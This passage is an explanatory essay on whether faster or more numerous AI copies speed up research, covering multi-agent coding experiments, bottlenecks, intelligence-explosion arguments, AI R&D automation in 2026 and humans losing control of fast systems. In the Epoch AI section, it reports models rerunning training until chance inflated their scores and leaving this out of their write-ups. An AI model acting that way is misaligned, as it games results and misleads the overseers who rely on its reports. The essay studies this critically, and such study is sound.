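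The gains were larger on hard tasks, but often for a reason unrelated to the number of copies. On a tool for managing databases, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47 percent of the tests alone and 77 percent with helpers. It passed 75 percent alone when given a short instruction to study the original program first and check every recorded behaviour. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88 percent alone without that instruction, and helpers added only two percentage points.

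Other coding experiments found larger benefits from bigger teams:

- *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes software that detects conflicts as agents write. Raising the maximum team size from two to eight increased the number of projects completed from 7 to 10 out of 16, and the cost from $199 to $429. The total time stayed at about 13 hours, so the extra agents improved the results without delivering them sooner.
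- In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), a lead agent with two workers who helped with planning scored 3.2 percent higher than a single agent, and one with sixteen scored 7.1 percent higher. Workers who wrote or checked code stopped adding anything once there were four.

In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Lyu et al., 2026), by contrast, a manager divided one project less carefully among eight agents than among fewer, and several agents changed the same module at once. The paper also cites an industrial project in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that could build a working Linux kernel. This shows that a team of agents can finish a large project, but not how long one agent would have taken.

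The largest teams tested in a controlled experiment had 100 members. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran copies of a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 12 tasks that software could score, including formal proofs and fast code for graphics processors. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and team members shared notes on a forum. On all four tasks tried with very large teams, the score fell as the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten, with software keeping the best result, beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 percent. They also beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On one task, writing a proof that a computer could check, they scored 54.8 out of 100 against 19.0.

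Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If a team's scores have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ, the best of N teams should score approximately

μ + σ√(2 ln N)

when N is large. Sharing notes raises the mean, and running many teams gives more chances of an unusually good result. A single large team gets only one chance. But the second term grows so slowly that returns still diminish, and without a reliable way to recognise the best result it disappears.

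### Speed against numbers

Extra speed doesn't suffer from these losses. If every researcher and every experiment ran 200 times faster, a field would make the same discoveries in the same order in a two-hundredth of the time. Hiring 200 times as many researchers would multiply progress by only 200^λ. To match the faster field, it would need about 750 times as many researchers if λ is 0.8 and 40,000 times as many if λ is 0.5. (Experiments often can't run faster, which reduces the advantage of speed.)

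By this measure, some extra speed is clearly worth buying at 2026 prices. Xiaomi charged three times as much per token for ten times the speed, and a researcher working ten times faster is worth 18 copies at ordinary speed if λ is 0.8 and 100 if it is 0.5. But the last increases in speed cost more than they are worth. In Erdil's example, running a model 1.8 times faster cost about 260 times as much per token, and would make it worth only two or three ordinary copies.

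Current agents don't always make good use of the extra thinking that speed allows. On one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, agents scored 52.0 when they worked for six hours and only 52.7 when they worked for 12, while a team of two working for six hours gained 5.4 points. Lyu and colleagues found that agents in long sessions kept making small edits to the same code, and that restarting with an empty conversation led to faster early progress. This is a problem with long sessions more than with speed, since a fast agent could restart too.

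The best argument for running many copies of an AI is that they could cooperate in ways that people can't. They wouldn't need to be persuaded to share credit, and a skill learned by one copy could reach all the others much faster than it could spread through a company of 10,000 people. Copies working on different problems could send their most useful experiences to a central cluster, which would train the model on them and distribute the updated parameters, perhaps every hour. Ordinary training already works somewhat like this, since thousands of GPUs process different examples and combine the resulting corrections to the model.

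Training a model on one subject can make it worse at others, and copies that specialise are no longer identical. Having the same skills doesn't let a copy know what another has just done, much as programmers sometimes can't follow code they wrote the night before. Copies also won't necessarily cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reports an experiment in which groups of models had to maximise their joint revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible result and the weaker o3-mini 50 percent, and several capable models withheld information although they would have lost nothing by sharing it. Clear rules for communication and small rewards for sharing helped.

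In the team experiments described above, the agents shared only text and files, so the results don't show what copies could gain by pooling what they learn in their parameters. Pooling might raise λ considerably, but it would also make the copies more alike, which is a disadvantage when they need to try different ideas.

### A fast manager over slow workers

Extra copies can also be combined with extra speed. Hanson, who expects brain emulations to run at many different speeds, gives the example of a company with 256 workers and 64 line managers at ordinary speed, under a chief executive who runs 21 times faster. If everyone ran at ordinary speed and each manager could supervise only four people, the line managers would need 16 managers above them, then four, then one. The fast chief executive does the work of all 21, so decisions pass through one level above the line managers instead of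 three.

One objection is that 16 workers, four line managers and a chief executive, all running 16 times faster than a person, could do the same work. This company would have 21 minds instead of 321, so it would need far less memory and less coordination. Hanson's arrangement makes more sense if high speed is disproportionately expensive, or if the job needs 256 different specialists.

Running language models at high speed is expensive, so it may be best to pay for it only for the agent that the others wait for. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, 20 for planning and combining results and 80 for work that can be divided perfectly among workers. With 200 workers, the project takes 20.4 hours, and no number of workers could bring it below 20. If the lead agent, which does the planning and combining, runs 2.5 times faster, the time falls to 8.4 hours. OpenAI charges double for tokens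 in its Fast mode. If only the lead agent's tokens are billed at double the price, the whole project costs about 20 percent more, assuming tokens are spread evenly over the 100 hours.

Companies already mix agents of different ability in this way. In the coding experiment with planning workers, a team with a strong lead and 16 cheaper workers came within 1.4 points of a team made up only of the stronger model, and cost 70 percent less. But a manager can be a bottleneck. Anthropic's lead agent had to wait for every worker in a group to finish before it could continue, so one slow search could hold up the whole team. Wang and colleagues found that teams in which one agent assigned the work did worse than teams of equals, but their manager ran on the same small model as its workers and was no faster.

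## Whether faster thought gives faster results

Extra hardware that makes an AI think faster benefits its owner only if results also arrive faster. In Alexander's example, an Einstein-level AI goes from one discovery every five years to one every nine days, but this assumes that it spends the whole five years thinking. Most research also involves waiting for things like cells to grow, a workshop to build a prototype or a program to finish running. Amdahl's law applies to such a project as it does to a program, with the waiting as the serial part.

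| Share of time spent waiting | Speed-up with thought 200 times faster | Time per discovery | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 9 days | none |
| 10% | 9.6 | 6 months | 10 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 years | 2 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 4.5 years | 1.1 |

If half the time is spent waiting for experiments, the AI finishes 2.5 years' worth of thinking in less than five days but still waits 2.5 years for the experiments. Doubling its speed again would save about two days per discovery, while making the experiments 10 percent shorter would save three months.

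A project's total waiting time isn't fixed, however. Suppose an engineer wants to know which of 1,024 temperature settings is the first to make a material fail, and each test takes a week. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time takes ten weeks. An engineer with enough equipment for 31 tests at once can narrow the range to a thirty-second of its size each week and finish in two weeks, though this takes 62 tests instead of ten. A fast AI could shorten many projects by running more tests at once or by planning its experiments better. It could not shorten an individual test, such as a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

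### Bottlenecks and the pace of science

In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet turned this into a general argument against runaway self-improvement. Tomasik quotes his claim that when one part of a system can improve itself, "other parts of the system will inevitably start acting as bottlenecks". Tomasik compares this to Liebig's law of the minimum, the principle that the scarcest resource limits growth.

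Chollet is probably right that bottlenecks will appear, but we can't infer from that alone how much progress will come first. A bottleneck that takes up a tenth of the original time still allows up to a tenfold speed-up. Once thinking is fast, people will also put more of their money and effort into the remaining bottlenecks.

James Fodor, in a critique of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, argues that the bottlenecks are severe. New technology requires tests on real mechanical, chemical, biological or social systems, and he thinks simulation could replace few of these tests because most such simulations are far beyond any computer. To use its inventions, an AI would also need factories, energy, raw materials and legal permits. Fodor considers it absurd that research could take an AI from below human level to far above it in days, since no scientific or engineering project has moved that fast.

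In reply, a reader quoted a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a fast AI works out how proteins fold, orders proteins by post and uses them to build microscopic machines, which build better ones within days. Fodor answered that the post could deliver only small quantities in that time, and that making more would require laboratories, which take time to build and equip. They disagree largely about whether self-copying machines could replace most of the usual construction work, and nobody has built such machines.

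Fodor's historical argument is less convincing than his point about experiments. People did the thinking in every past project, so the record does not show how long those projects would have taken if the thinking had been almost instantaneous.

Sandberg also points to a physical limit on how fast an AI could learn from the world. A sensor that takes readings 200 times as often collects 1/200 as much light per reading, so random noise can hide the signal. Large machines also respond slowly to commands. Fast computation is therefore most useful in small systems with strong signals.

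### One jump or lasting growth

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* challenges a stronger claim, that AIs would improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they were as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because fast growth often levels off. A well-known model from 1960 used a similar curve for the world's population, and predicted that the population would be infinite by 2026.

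Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law from 1971 to 2014, but they had to increase spending to do so because the productivity of their research fell eighteenfold.

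Even if research productivity falls, a speed-up could bring very rapid progress at first. Suppose that chip research had run 200 times faster from 1971, including its experiments and factories, with no increase in the number of researchers. If productivity fell steadily as chips improved, the field would have made the progress that actually took the next 43 years in about 15 months. If productivity then fell eighteenfold again, the same amount of further progress would have taken about 23 years.

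Tomasik attributes a similar view of the whole economy to Hanson, who argues that faster minds would raise output once but would not necessarily make it grow faster from then on. Tomasik replies that even a single jump could change the balance of power between people and machines.

A series of jumps would require each improvement to speed up the AI enough to offset the added difficulty of the next. In Alexander's example, each breakthrough makes the AI 10 percent faster, so the intervals between breakthroughs shrink from nine days towards zero. If each breakthrough is also 10 percent harder than the last, the intervals stay at nine days. If each is 20 percent harder, they lengthen, and the 26th breakthrough takes about 79 days. An explosion therefore depends on speed growing faster than difficulty. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes that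 positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become strong enough to dominate everything else.

Tomasik, who expects a gradual transition, writes the usual argument for an intelligence explosion as two equations. While people build AIs, intelligence I grows at a constant rate, dI/dt = c. Once AIs design their successors, the growth rate is proportional to I, dI/dt = kI. He sees no good reason to assume the second equation, because the problems may get harder as the AIs get smarter. He also notes that people are now improving systems much less intelligent than themselves, which ought to be easier than improving their equals.

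Tomasik still considers speed and copying perhaps the strongest reasons to expect a rapid takeoff, because AIs might experience many years of research in what would be only a few months for people. He doubts that this would let one project take over the world, because any rich and technically advanced group close behind could also run fast AIs.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs little besides thought, so the effect of faster thinking should be clearest there. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI will speed up fields that rely on reasoning or simulation more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development.

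On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Human referees can take months or years to check a difficult proof, so formalising this one removed a long wait and much of the doubt about its correctness. It is unclear from the dates how much speed contributed to the result, compared with the models' ability or the number of attempts.

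Results without a formal proof still have to wait for people to check them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If AIs write papers much faster than people can check them, checking becomes the bottleneck unless computers can do it too.

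The benefit of a faster result also depends on when it would otherwise have arrived. Sandberg cites Bostrom's argument that the value of a discovery is only the value of having it sooner. A proof that someone would have found next year anyway is worth one year's use, while a proof that might otherwise have taken another 35 years is worth much more.

### AI research in 2026

Faster thought would speed up some parts of AI research more than others. Developing an idea and writing the code take thought, but finding out whether the idea works usually requires training a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help.

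| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The Rundown AI cautions that researchers gave the agents a different mix of tasks in October, so some of the rise may come from better choices about what to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of tasks that involved writing code for running models.

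In October, the agents worked for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. This measures activity, and the increase in useful results may be much smaller. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the computing available for them had also grown substantially, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed a person to step in at least once. A faster agent would reach that point sooner but would still have to wait for the person.

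Researchers in OpenAI's interviews still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Epoch AI tested AI models on a whole research project instead of separate tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their work with a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

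Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also made training slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar training times and left out gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15 percent.

Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate their results. Sol didn't mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. An owner would therefore need someone to check all such research, which would add another delay.

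Two newer models had probably seen the human method during training, and they still failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. So part of the difficulty was in making the idea work. Faster thinking would have let the models try again sooner, but they would still have had to interpret their experiments correctly and wait for the computing to finish. On eight GPUs, 3,000 GPU-hours take almost 16 days.

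### Would scarce computing hold back AI researchers?

Suppose that AIs could do all the thinking in AI research, and that their owner could increase the amount of thinking 200-fold without getting any more computing for experiments. Economists would describe the outcome with a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If thinking and computing start out equally important, a standard formula is

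pace of research = (½L^r + ½K^r)^(1/r)

L is the amount of thinking and K is the amount of computing for experiments, each relative to its starting level. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − r). The table shows what happens when L rises and K stays at 1.

| Elasticity | Pace with 200 times the thinking | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 16 |
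| 1 | 14 | no limit |
| 2.6 | 69 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting. A small change in the elasticity can turn a minor improvement into a very large one.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave about 2.6, which would mean that researchers can largely make up for scarce computing. The other version, in which useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, gave about zero. These estimates can't settle the dispute, because four companies over ten years provide little data and none of them ever had 200 times more researchers for the same computing.

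The two versions differ mainly on whether small experiments are good enough. If a method that works in a small model also works in a large one, AI researchers can test many ideas with little compute, and more efficient algorithms will reduce the compute needed for each test. If some methods can be judged only at full size, the company will mostly use a more efficient algorithm to train a bigger model, and the next experiment will take as much compute as the last. Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments are mixed evidence, because short runs helped to predict long ones but didn't always identify the best method.

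Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives an optimistic forecast. It estimates that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort, because models become about ten times more efficient to run each year and the amount of hardware for running them grows about 2.5-fold. It concludes that AI would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

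Scarce computing can greatly lower such a forecast. Suppose that L grows 25-fold a year and that computing for experiments grows 2.5-fold, like the hardware for running models. With an elasticity of 1, the formula makes research about 8 times faster after one year and 62 times faster after two. With an elasticity of 0.5, the figures are 4.5 and 12. Both results would be remarkable, but they would be lower if ideas get harder to find or AI researchers duplicate each other's work (a λ below 1), which the formula leaves out.

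Forecasts for partial automation are more modest. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Tom Davidson guesses that automating 20 percent of the thinking in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40 percent about 1.8 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives 1.25 and 1.67 if the automated tasks take no time. Davidson lists the tasks that AI still can't do among the reasons progress might be slower than he expects.

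According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, weighted by the time the work would take people. If that work had taken no human time and everything else had stayed the same, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of about 1.35. That is less than the roughly twofold acceleration METR found, but Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead.

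Better estimates will need a detailed account of what AI researchers do. Epoch AI has divided the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current AI automates each, from 0 to 5. Repeating the ratings could show which tasks remain when the rest are automated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* lists computing power and tasks that resist automation as possible constraints on OpenAI's research.

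A true hardware overhang would ease this kind of scarcity. An owner with 200 times the hardware could split it between thinking and experiments, and so run far more experiments at once. But a single large training run would still need hundreds of thousands of steps in order. Much like the engineer with 31 samples, the owner could finish in fewer rounds but couldn't shorten a round.

### People who cannot keep up

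Faster results can also cause trouble for the people who have to respond to them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. At that pace, the first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. If technology speeds up tenfold but people do not, they are roughly like someone who has to handle a full day's events while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

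Sandberg calls such acceleration "time compression" and says it creates two kinds of gap. A cybernetic gap opens when a system changes faster than its controllers can follow and correct it. An ethical gap opens when a system acts faster than people can decide what they want it to do. Computers may help close the first gap by controlling other computers, but people still have to choose the goals, which takes as long as before.

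Speed can also make control easier. A slow helmsman turns too late and then too far, so the boat swings from side to side, while a faster one keeps it steady. Japan's earthquake warning system can stop trains before the shaking reaches them. The benefit depends on how fast the controller is relative to the thing it controls, so control gets no easier if both speed up equally.

In financial markets, acting faster can mean acting on unchecked information. Automated trades took about a second around 2000, and by 2010 some took less than ten milliseconds. In 2013, the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier, and oil prices jumped, apparently because traders or their programs mistook the tweet for current news. Checking it would have taken too long. Once prices were moving, even a trader who knew the truth had reason to trade in the same direction.

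Competition makes it hard to slow down voluntarily. When the fastest competitor takes most of the reward, each has a reason to skip safety checks. Sandberg cites a model in which teams racing to build a powerful AI tend to produce an unsafe one. People may also be left out, because the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with each other.

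Some decisions need time because people are morally responsible for them. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, which leaves just enough time for a telephone call. The flight between Islamabad and Delhi takes only about five minutes. A faster computer could recommend a response sooner, but its speed would not give it any more information about whether the launch was an accident.

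Sandberg thinks governments could speed up routine decisions, at the risk of making them opaque and neglecting questions that need judgment. They could also slow the machines down, for example by imposing delays on stock trades, or give priority to technology that reduces the risks. Stock exchanges already use automatic circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices or volumes cross a set limit. These act faster than any person could, but they respond only to the kinds of trouble their designers anticipated.
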